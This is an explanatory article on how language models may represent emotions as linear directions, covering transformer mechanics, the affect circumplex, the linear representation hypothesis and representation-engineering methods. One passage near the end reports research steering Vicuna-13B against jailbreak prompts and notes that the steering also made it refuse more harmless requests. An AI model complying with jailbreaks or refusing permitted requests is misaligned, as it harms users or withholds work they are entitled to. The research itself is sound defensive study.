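# Emotion directions in language models: the linear representation hypothesis and representation engineering

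## Activations, directions and the psychology of affect

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each word or word fragment it receives, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Ordinary concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and activations lie further along a concept's direction when the text has more to do with that concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent concepts this way. Representation engineering is the practice of reading and controlling a model's high-level concepts by finding and changing such patterns. Emotions have become a test case for both. For example, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

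### One sentence through a transformer

Today's best-known language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar blocks (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). An example sentence from Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) can illustrate what the blocks do: "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off." Readers hear frustration in it, although none of its words is overtly negative.

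The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A table then supplies a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this first vector, the embedding, to a context-free definition. Apart from information about its position, "Monday" starts with the same vector in this sentence as it would in a railway timetable.

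Each block then changes the vector in two steps. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After *k* blocks it is simply

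x_k = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_k + m_k)

where x_0 is the embedding and a_i and m_i are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block *i*. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At the token "off", each head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it. It multiplies their vectors by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at "off". The MLP also multiplies by a matrix, but it suppresses values below a threshold before multiplying again. Information only moves forward through the text, so the vector at "Monday" can reflect only "Another Monday", while the vector at "off" can reflect nearly the whole sentence. If the model represents the frustration at all, it has to combine information from several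 tokens, and someone who measures at "Monday" will probably miss it.

After the last block comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by this matrix gives one score per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

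Without its blocks, a model would go straight from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a network can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Anything that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence, including its emotional tone, has to come from what the blocks add.

### Vectors and angles

Length and direction work the same way in two dimensions as in the thousands of dimensions of an activation, so a two-dimensional example is enough. Suppose a researcher estimates that the vector for joy is (3, 4). Its norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the vector by 5 gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

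The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of an activation with a unit direction is its projection, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. For the activation (2, 1), the projection on **u** is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their norms, so it depends only on the angle between them. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

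| Activation | Norm | Projection on **u** | Cosine similarity with **u** |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, −3) | 5.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| (−3, −4) | 5.00 | −5.0 | −1.00 |

Doubling an activation doubles its projection but does not change its cosine, so the two measures can rank two texts differently for joy. The third activation is longer than the first two but has no joy component. An experimenter can also split an activation into a part along **u** and a remainder perpendicular to it. For example, (2, 1) is 2**u** plus (0.8, −0.6). The experimenter can then enlarge or delete the first part without changing the remainder.

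The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, which is a reason to study directions instead. If one rotated the stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, the model would make the same predictions with different numbers in each position. So there is no reason to expect the 700th entry, for example, to mean anything by itself.

Some concepts need a subspace rather than a single direction. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. For example, combining two different directions along a tabletop can reach any point on its surface, but none above it. Attention heads typically work in subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions, which lets different heads use the same residual stream without interfering with each other.

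Principal component analysis finds directions in a collection of vectors without anyone specifying in advance what those directions should mean. After the average is subtracted from each vector, the first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. The calculation doesn't use any information about emotion, so a person has to inspect a component and decide whether to call it something like "pleasantness".

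### More directions than dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions that are all perpendicular to each other, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a network uses directions that are *almost* perpendicular instead. The number of such directions grows exponentially with *n*.

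Concepts interfere with each other when their directions are not exactly orthogonal. Two directions 88 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.035. If an activation contains the first concept at strength 10, its projection on the second will be about 0.35, even when the second concept is absent. This interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are active at once, because the small errors then rarely add up, and thresholds like those in the MLPs can remove many of them.

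Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, as Elhage and colleagues stress, and Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may be wrong. If it is right, a small projection on a fear direction is weak evidence that a text is related to fear.

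### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

Psychologists use "affect" as an umbrella term for emotions, moods and simpler states of feeling good or bad. Research on affect often uses two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or subdued it is). Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and subdued, distress is unpleasant and activated, and gloom is unpleasant and subdued.

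Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that emotion words form a circle in a plane defined by pleasure and arousal. Pleasure is at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and relaxation at 315. He tested this on 28 words. In one study, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and arranged the categories in a circle, with opposites facing each other. This put "happy" at 7.8 degrees, "tense" at 92.8, "sad" at 207.5 and "calm" at 316.2. Another 34 students grouped the words by similarity. A scaling method that places similar words close together, without assuming a circle, produced almost the same map from their groupings, and so did direct ratings of pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variance in the others.

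Russell then had 343 students rate how well a long list of adjectives described how they had felt that day, and computed principal components for 28 of the adjectives. The first two components again looked like pleasure and arousal, but they accounted for only 45.8% of the variance, and the next three together added another 13.1%. Some of the remaining variance was probably noise, since single-word ratings are unreliable. Still, the circle describes people's concepts of emotion better than it describes their reports of their own states.

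*The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) cites studies that found the same two dimensions in self-reported feelings, in affect words in many cultures and in ratings of facial expressions. The circular shape is less well established. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) notes that psychologists increasingly describe the shape as a V, with neutral states at the point, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be high in arousal.

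Valence and arousal also leave out much of what distinguishes emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they sit close together on the circumplex. Russell used this example in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino (October 2016)*, where he said that the two differ in what sets them off and in what people typically do next. A third dimension, dominance (roughly, how much power one has over the situation), separates them better, but the circumplex omits it. A direction in a language model that separates pleasant from unpleasant text may therefore represent only valence. Researchers who call it a fear direction need to show that it also separates fear from anger.

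### Emotions, moods and the sentiment of a text

An emotion category is a kind of emotion, such as anger or relief. Everyday vocabulary has more words for some categories than for others. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, observes that English has many words for anger, including "annoyed", "livid" and "enraged", but only "relief" for relief. A study that estimates one vector for each of these words would therefore have several vectors for anger and only one for relief.

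Moods are harder to define. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026) gives the common view that emotions are short and have an identifiable cause, while moods last longer, are milder and have no clear cause. Lane bases this partly on a review of more than 100 academic definitions and on written answers from 106 people. Ortony rejects duration as a test because some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours. He instead asks whether the state is *about* something. Sadness about a lost election is an emotion, but someone who is sad about things in general is in a mood. Ortony's criterion is easier to apply to written text, because writers often mention what the grief is about but seldom how long it lasted.

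In computational linguistics, sentiment usually means whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. This definition doesn't specify whose sentiment it is. Mohammad distinguishes the writer, the reader and the people in the text, and shows that their sentiments can differ. A newsreader who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis describes a terrible event but may not be expressing any feeling of her own. When Drew reports that Jamie kept gushing about a television episode, the enthusiasm is Jamie's. The sentence about Monday has negative sentiment and conveys frustration about the working week, but one line isn't enough to tell whether its writer was in a bad mood that day.

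All of these differ from feeling an emotion. Russell told Emotion Researcher that concepts must be kept apart from the events they are concepts of, and that he can judge an ancient battle sad without feeling sad. In his experiments, the students who sorted word cards used their knowledge of emotions, which they could have done equally well in any mood, while the 343 people who rated their day reported feelings. A language model whose activations distinguish fear from calm has done something like the card sorting. Ortony's definition also requires an emotion to be a conscious experience, which no pattern of activations establishes by itself. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

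### Having a direction and using it

A claim about what a direction represents is easy to get wrong. Suppose someone averages a model's activations over frightening stories, subtracts the average over calm ones, and finds that new frightening stories project strongly onto the resulting vector. The vector might represent fear, but it could equally represent darkness or the short sentences that writers use in tense scenes.

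Beckmann and Queloz illustrate three tests with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction responded to the bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures (sensitivity). It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, and more weakly to other landmarks (specificity). When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge (causal role).

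Emotions make each test harder. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single named object, whereas fear shades into nervousness, shares its valence and arousal with anger, and can be present in a passage that never mentions it. The causal test is also open to doubt, because subtracting one average activation from another gives a direction whether or not any later layer depends on it, and a large enough push along almost any direction will disturb what a model writes. What evidence would show that a model has a direction for an emotion and that it uses that direction?

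## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use "the linear representation hypothesis" to refer to several different claims about what it means for a model to have a direction for a concept. One claim could be true of fear in a particular model while another is false, so it matters which claim an experiment tests.

### From word vectors to features

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig examined the word vectors of recurrent neural networks, an earlier kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time. Some relations between words turned out to be nearly constant offsets:

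emb("queen") − emb("king") ≈ emb("woman") − emb("man")

where emb(w) is the vector for the word w. If the same offset appears in many such pairs, it can serve as a gender vector, and adding it to "king" should land near "queen".

Analogy questions test this. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the experimenter computes emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c) and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on such questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that GloVe's accuracy fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. GloVe evidently had usable offsets for only some relations.

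The hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It took this form in Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition. Lee and colleagues found 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The claim doesn't specify how many features it covers. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguished a weak version, in which networks represent some or many features this way, from a strong version that covers all or nearly all of them. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the rest. He later clarified in a comment that by "well supported" he meant roughly that one can often find uncontroversial examples.

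The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the circles in which some models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues complain, its defenders can always reply that a failed feature wasn't one of the "some" it covers. The weak version would also remain true if no emotion had a direction.

### Subspaces, probes and interventions

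Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked what it means to represent even one concept linearly. They found three answers in earlier work:

- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ in the same direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation, for example whether the output will be in French.
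- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

For sadness, the subspace claim would be that the activations for sad and neutral versions of a text differ by the same vector for every text. The measurement claim would be that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can be used to distinguish sad texts from others. The intervention claim would be that adding a vector to the activation makes the continuation sadder without changing its topic.

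To connect the three, Park and colleagues looked at the very end of the model, where the final vector meets the unembedding matrix. Write λ(x) for the final vector of text x, and γ(y) for the row of the matrix that belongs to token y. The logit of y is then λ(x)·γ(y). Under the softmax, the log-odds of one token over another are the difference between their logits, so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

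The difference between the two rows therefore works as a probe. The subspace claim implies the measurement claim because it requires the differences for all gender pairs to be parallel, so a single direction, γ̄, can be used to measure gender for every pair.

Intervening means adding a vector λ̄ to λ(x), which raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). So λ̄ should have a positive dot product with the gender direction γ̄ and a dot product of zero with the directions for concepts that should stay fixed, such as language or capitalization. These conditions don't require λ̄ to point the same way as γ̄, so each concept has one vector for reading it and another for intervening on it.

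### Why the ordinary dot product is arbitrary

Park and colleagues show that training gives no reason to trust the angles between directions as a way to compare concepts, because training depends on the vectors only through the predicted probabilities. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the inverse transpose of A can change the angles, but it leaves every dot product λ(x)·γ(y), and therefore every prediction, the same.

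In two dimensions, for example, suppose the gender difference is (1, 0) and the English-to-French difference is (0, 1), at a right angle. Let A turn (a, b) into (a + b, b), so that its inverse transpose turns (a, b) into (a, b − a). Applying A to the two differences gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Applying the inverse transpose to a text vector (2, 1) gives (2, −1), and its dot products with the new differences are still 2 and 1. The model gives the same output in both versions, although the gender and language differences are perpendicular only in the first.

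Multiplying vectors by a matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel but may not preserve right angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports a related theorem from 2024 that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have a given linear property or none do.

To get meaningful angles, Park and colleagues added a principle of their own. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and English-to-French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't be in both French and Russian. Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and call any inner product (a generalized dot product) that achieves this a causal inner product. They also assume that knowing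 one concept of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says little about a separable one. From this they arrive at

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. In effect, the formula first rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then takes an ordinary dot product. Applying A changes the covariance matrix in just the way that leaves the result unchanged. In the rescaled space, the reading vector and the added vector also coincide. The principle does not determine the formula completely, however. It leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity.

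They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones plus a few like gender and country-to-capital. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair aligned with it better than random word pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. When they added the gender vector to the final vector for "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen".

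Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, even those that should not be. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. Rescaling by the covariance can also push random vectors towards right angles.

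This objection seems right, and it applies to more than the angles. Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged. Under the log-odds equation, the lack of change in the "King" odds is another measurement of the same near-perpendicularity. The consistent offsets are better evidence, because random directions would not line up across word pairs.

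Emotions are also hard to define with pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for two playing cards, or for words that begin with k and q. A concept like truthfulness has no token pair at all, and neither does the frustration in Mohammad's sentence about Monday. Park and colleagues later extended their account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025).

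### Why training might favor directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes two mechanisms that could explain why concepts are linear. It uses a simplified picture of language in which a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token determines all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open.

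Suppose that, for texts that leave gender open, the model has learned the correct odds of female to male, and that these odds don't depend on any other concept. Then, by the log-odds equation, λ(x) has the same dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) as with γ(woman) − γ(man) for every such text x. The two differences must therefore agree on the subspace that the vectors λ(x) span, so they are parallel there. The independence condition is demanding, because in real text, for example, rulers are male more often than people in general are.

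The other mechanism concerns texts that do settle gender. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, so training keeps pushing up the log-odds in favor of "queen". For each pair of words, this amounts to separating "she" texts from "he" texts. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the text vectors are held fixed, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, turns the difference vectors of all such pairs towards the direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. The proof covers a simplified piece of the training problem, but it doesn't need the concepts to be independent.

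In simulations with three to seven interrelated concepts, the token differences for a given concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1. LLaMA-2 matched the prediction much more loosely. The offset between French sentences and their Spanish translations aligned better with the French-to-Spanish token direction than with unrelated directions, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

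The assumption that a token reveals every concept is especially doubtful for emotions, since a writer's mood often doesn't show in the next word. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and show that, under milder conditions, the final vector is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of each combination of concepts given the text. They derive offsets, probes and steering vectors from this relation.

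### The last layer and the middle layers

All of these proofs start from the formula for the logits, which describes only the vector just before the unembedding matrix. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, yet experimenters usually get their best results there. Lee and colleagues give examples of probes and interventions, for sentiment and for political perspective, that work best in middle layers. In a 2025 study of six behaviors, including pessimism and sycophancy, Agarwal, Navani and Barez found that probes and interventions both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The known non-linear representations come most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

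Researchers have guesses about why features might be linear in the middle layers. A single matrix multiplication can pick out a linear feature, so later layers can use it with little computation. Frequency in the training data may also matter. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that relations whose terms often occur together, like country and capital, tend to be linear in middle layers, while rarer ones, like company and chief executive, tend not to be. Neither observation is a proof, so for now anyone who reports an emotion direction at a middle layer has to rely on measurements at that layer.

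### Othello and the definition of a feature

Measurements can also mislead if the researcher looks for the wrong feature, as in a well-known case involving the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it access to the board or the rules. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear ones did poorly, which suggested that the model tracked the board but did not represent it with linear directions.

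Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their linear probes looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. These are their accuracies, in percent, at three of the eight points where they read the activations:

| Probe | First | Fourth | Seventh |
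| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game scores 61.8%, so the first linear probe found almost nothing. The model has the same information about the board in all three rows, but the representation is linear only when squares are labeled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A square is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of the two facts can express that rule.

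The model also used these directions. When Nanda and colleagues pushed activations along them to flip a piece, the model's predictions for the altered board had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. Late in the game, though, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also used shortcuts that didn't rely on the full board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found evidence of board representations in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

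Something similar could easily happen with emotions. Suppose a model tracks whether the current speaker is sad. A linear probe for "Jamie is sad" might then do badly on dialogues in which Jamie and Drew take turns, because the answer depends on both the speaker's mood and who is speaking. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of sadness, when the probe failed because its labels described Jamie rather than the current speaker.

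### A displacement is not a probe

Even with the right label, two researchers can extract different things and call both the sadness direction. One might subtract the average activation on neutral texts from the average on sad ones, which gives a displacement from one point in activation space to another. The other might train a linear probe and keep its weights. Both get a list of, say, 4,096 numbers.

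Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show why displacements and probes are different kinds of object. Suppose a change of coordinates turns each activation h into Ah + t. A displacement v is the difference between two activations, so t cancels and v becomes Av. To give the same readings, a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A (any bias term absorbs t).

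Suppose the displacement v and the probe w are both (0, 1). Under the matrix from the earlier example, v becomes (1, 1) and w stays (0, 1). Their dot product is 1 in both coordinate systems, so the probe responds to the displacement exactly as before. But the two vectors are identical in the original coordinates and 45 degrees apart in the new ones. Whether the probe and the mean difference point the same way thus depends on the choice of geometry as well as the model.

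Researchers often switch between the two roles. Projecting an activation onto a mean-difference direction treats a displacement as a probe. Some researchers do the reverse and add probe weights to activations. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state the geometry they assume, though they do not call either practice invalid. They accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular set of activations, but say that anyone who wants to generalize should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

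In a third sense of "linear", which comes from Elhage and colleagues' description of superposition, an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate this claim from the claim that linear probes can recover the features. If at most *k* features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* with non-linear decoding, but roughly as *k*² with linear probes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A model could therefore add a vector for relief to its activations even though no linear probe could read relief from them accurately.

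### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose testing specific claims instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. In their view, researchers make a claim testable by specifying a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of texts, and by stating whether the claim is about formation (the feature can be read linearly from the model's activations) or use (later computation depends on that representation).

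A direction can identify a concept from a model's activations but have little effect on the model's answers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, estimated directions for categories such as "mammal" or "part of Germany" and tested whether they could identify an item's category from its activation. They also subtracted the direction for the right category, added the one for a wrong category, and checked whether the model then rated the wrong category as more likely. For organisms, the directions in Llama 3.2 3B identified the right category 90% of the time and switched the model's answer 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B the figures were 80% and 12%. Random directions of the same length almost never worked in either model family. The Qwen result doesn't prove that the model ignores the category information, since it might use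 that information along a different direction from the one estimated.

Lee and colleagues' definition applies as follows to the claim that model M represents sadness linearly at layer 20. Let h(x) be the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token of text x. The texts come from a collection D of short first-person stories. Half have sad narrators, half have angry, frightened or calm ones, and both halves cover the same topics. Let s(x) be 1 if human readers judge the narrator to be sad and 0 otherwise, and allow an error rate of 10%.

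The formation claim is that some vector w and number b exist such that, for a story x drawn at random from D,

P(the sign of w·h(x) + b gives the wrong value of s(x)) ≤ 0.10

where a positive sign stands for "sad". Each choice affects what a success would mean. If only one story in ten were sad, a probe that always answered "not sad" would pass. If all the other stories were happy, a probe for valence would pass. The stories used for the test must also be new ones. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training stories perfectly even if someone assigns the labels at random.

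The use claim needs an intervention as well. Take a sad story x and a version x′ that tells the same events with a calm narrator, and choose a unit direction **u**. Since a probe and a mean difference are different objects, the claim has to say which of them supplies **u**. Then replace h(x) with

h(x) + (**u**·h(x′) − **u**·h(x)) **u**

This operation, called directional patching, replaces the activation's projection on **u** with the one from the calm version and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. According to the use claim, M then continues x about as sadly as it would continue x′.

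The experimenter has to judge this by the text that M writes, because the formula guarantees that the patched activation will show less sadness along any **u** on which x projects more strongly than x′. Patching only the last token might change the text little even if M does use the direction, since later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens of the sad story. A stricter version of the claim would require patching every token.

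## Representation engineering: reading and controlling concepts

To test whether a model uses a direction for sadness, researchers first have to find a candidate direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general procedure for doing both. Researchers show a model texts that vary in a concept, find a direction in its activations that tracks the variation, and then change the activations along that direction to see what happens. Much of the later work on emotion directions adapts parts of this procedure.

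### Starting from the top

The main alternative to representation engineering was mechanistic interpretability, which works upwards from neurons. Its practitioners look for circuits, small groups of connected components that do one job, such as identifying who received something in a sentence. Zou and colleagues object that this takes a lot of manual effort and has mostly explained simple mechanisms. They also doubt that circuits could explain a whole network even in principle, because networks with residual streams often keep working after researchers remove entire layers.

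That last argument seems weaker than the first, since a network could have circuits with backups, but the practical case doesn't depend on it. Zou and colleagues want to study representations at their own level, just as people study psychology without deriving it from neurotransmitters. They borrow the contrast between circuits and representations from neuroscience, where one school explains cognition by connections between neurons and another by patterns across populations of them. But a researcher working from the top down may find a fear direction without learning how the model computes it.

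### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their basic reading method linear artificial tomography (LAT), after brain scanning. It has three steps.

The researcher begins with a set of stimuli and a task template. To find a direction for happiness, for example, the researcher uses short scenarios, some happier than others, as the stimuli. The template contains an instruction to consider the happiness in the scenario and ends with the start of an answer, "The happiness of the scenario is". Without the template, even a vivid scenario may not produce a clear response, and accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues left it out.

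Zou and colleagues use a different template for what they call functions, which are things a model does, such as lying. For lying, the model gets the same material twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. For emotions, the two templates separate recognizing sadness in a scenario from writing sadly. They used the recognition template for their emotion vectors.

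Researchers then collect activations, usually at the last token of the template, where the model is about to predict how much happiness there is. They can also use the activations at the word "happiness" in the template, which can be more robust. In one test, Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint about the right answer to the prompt. For LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token, but only from 78.6% to 76.9% at "happiness".

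Finally, the researcher fits a linear model. By default, LAT sorts the stimuli into pairs, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, and scales the difference to length 1:

d_i = (h(s_i) − h(s_i′)) / ‖h(s_i) − h(s_i′)‖

Here h(s_i) and h(s_i′) are the activations for the two stimuli in pair *i*. The first principal component of these differences is the reading vector **v**. To score a new text, the researcher normalizes its activation in the same way as during fitting, then takes the dot product with **v**. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

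The pairs can be random, so nobody needs to know which scenario in a pair is happier. Suppose four pairs give the differences (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6), where the first coordinate tracks happiness. Their average is (0, 0), so averaging gives no direction. But the differences vary most along the first coordinate, so their first principal component is (1, 0).

When Zou and colleagues know the order of each pair, as with honest and dishonest instructions, they flip the sign of every other difference. Otherwise the differences would all point roughly the same way. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, so it would remove much of the direction it is meant to find.

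The procedure needs a few labels, although Zou and colleagues call it unsupervised. A principal component has no preferred sign, so (−1, 0) would be an equally good answer above, and only labeled examples can show which end is happy. They also used labels to choose the layer. A more serious problem is that the direction of greatest variation may not represent the concept. In their question-answering experiments, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the sampled examples happened to share some superficial feature, which the first component captured instead.

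### Changing the activations

The simplest controller is the reading vector itself, which pushes activations the same way whatever the input. A contrast vector depends on the input. The researcher runs the same question under two opposed prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. To edit several layers, the researcher starts with the earliest and recomputes the contrast vector at each one, because every edit changes what later layers receive. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

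Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. It adds small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the model's attention weights and trains them to imitate the edit. If r is the original model's activation and **v**_c the contrast vector, training minimizes

‖r_adapted − (r + α**v**_c + β**v**)‖

where α and β set the strength of each vector. For honesty, Zou and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0, so the reading vector played no part, and trained for only 40 to 80 steps. The adapters can then be merged into the model, which runs as fast as before.

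A vector can also act on an activation R in more than one way:

- Addition: R′ = R ± **v**
- Conditional amplification: R′ = R + sign(R·**v**) **v**
- Projecting out: R′ = R − (R·**v** / ‖**v**‖²) **v**

In practice the researcher multiplies **v** by a coefficient in the first two, to set the steering strength. With the joy direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example as **v**, the three operations give:

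| Activation | Add **v** | Amplify conditionally | Project out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (2.6, 1.8) | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−3, −4) | (−2.4, −3.2) | (−3.6, −4.8) | (0, 0) |

Addition makes both activations more joyful. Conditional amplification pushes each activation further toward the side it is already on, so the joyless one becomes more joyless. Projecting out, also called directional ablation, removes the joy component from both.

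Conditional amplification is useful for making a model respond more strongly to a concept without also responding to it where it is absent. Zou and colleagues tried this with a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Without control, the model refused 65% of harmful requests that came with a known jailbreak prompt. Adding the direction raised this to 78%, and conditional amplification raised it to 84%. On ordinary prompts, both methods made the model refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was slightly smaller with conditional amplification.

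The choice of controller made a larger difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the percentages of questions on which LLaMA-2-Chat gave the correct choice the highest probability:

| Control | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

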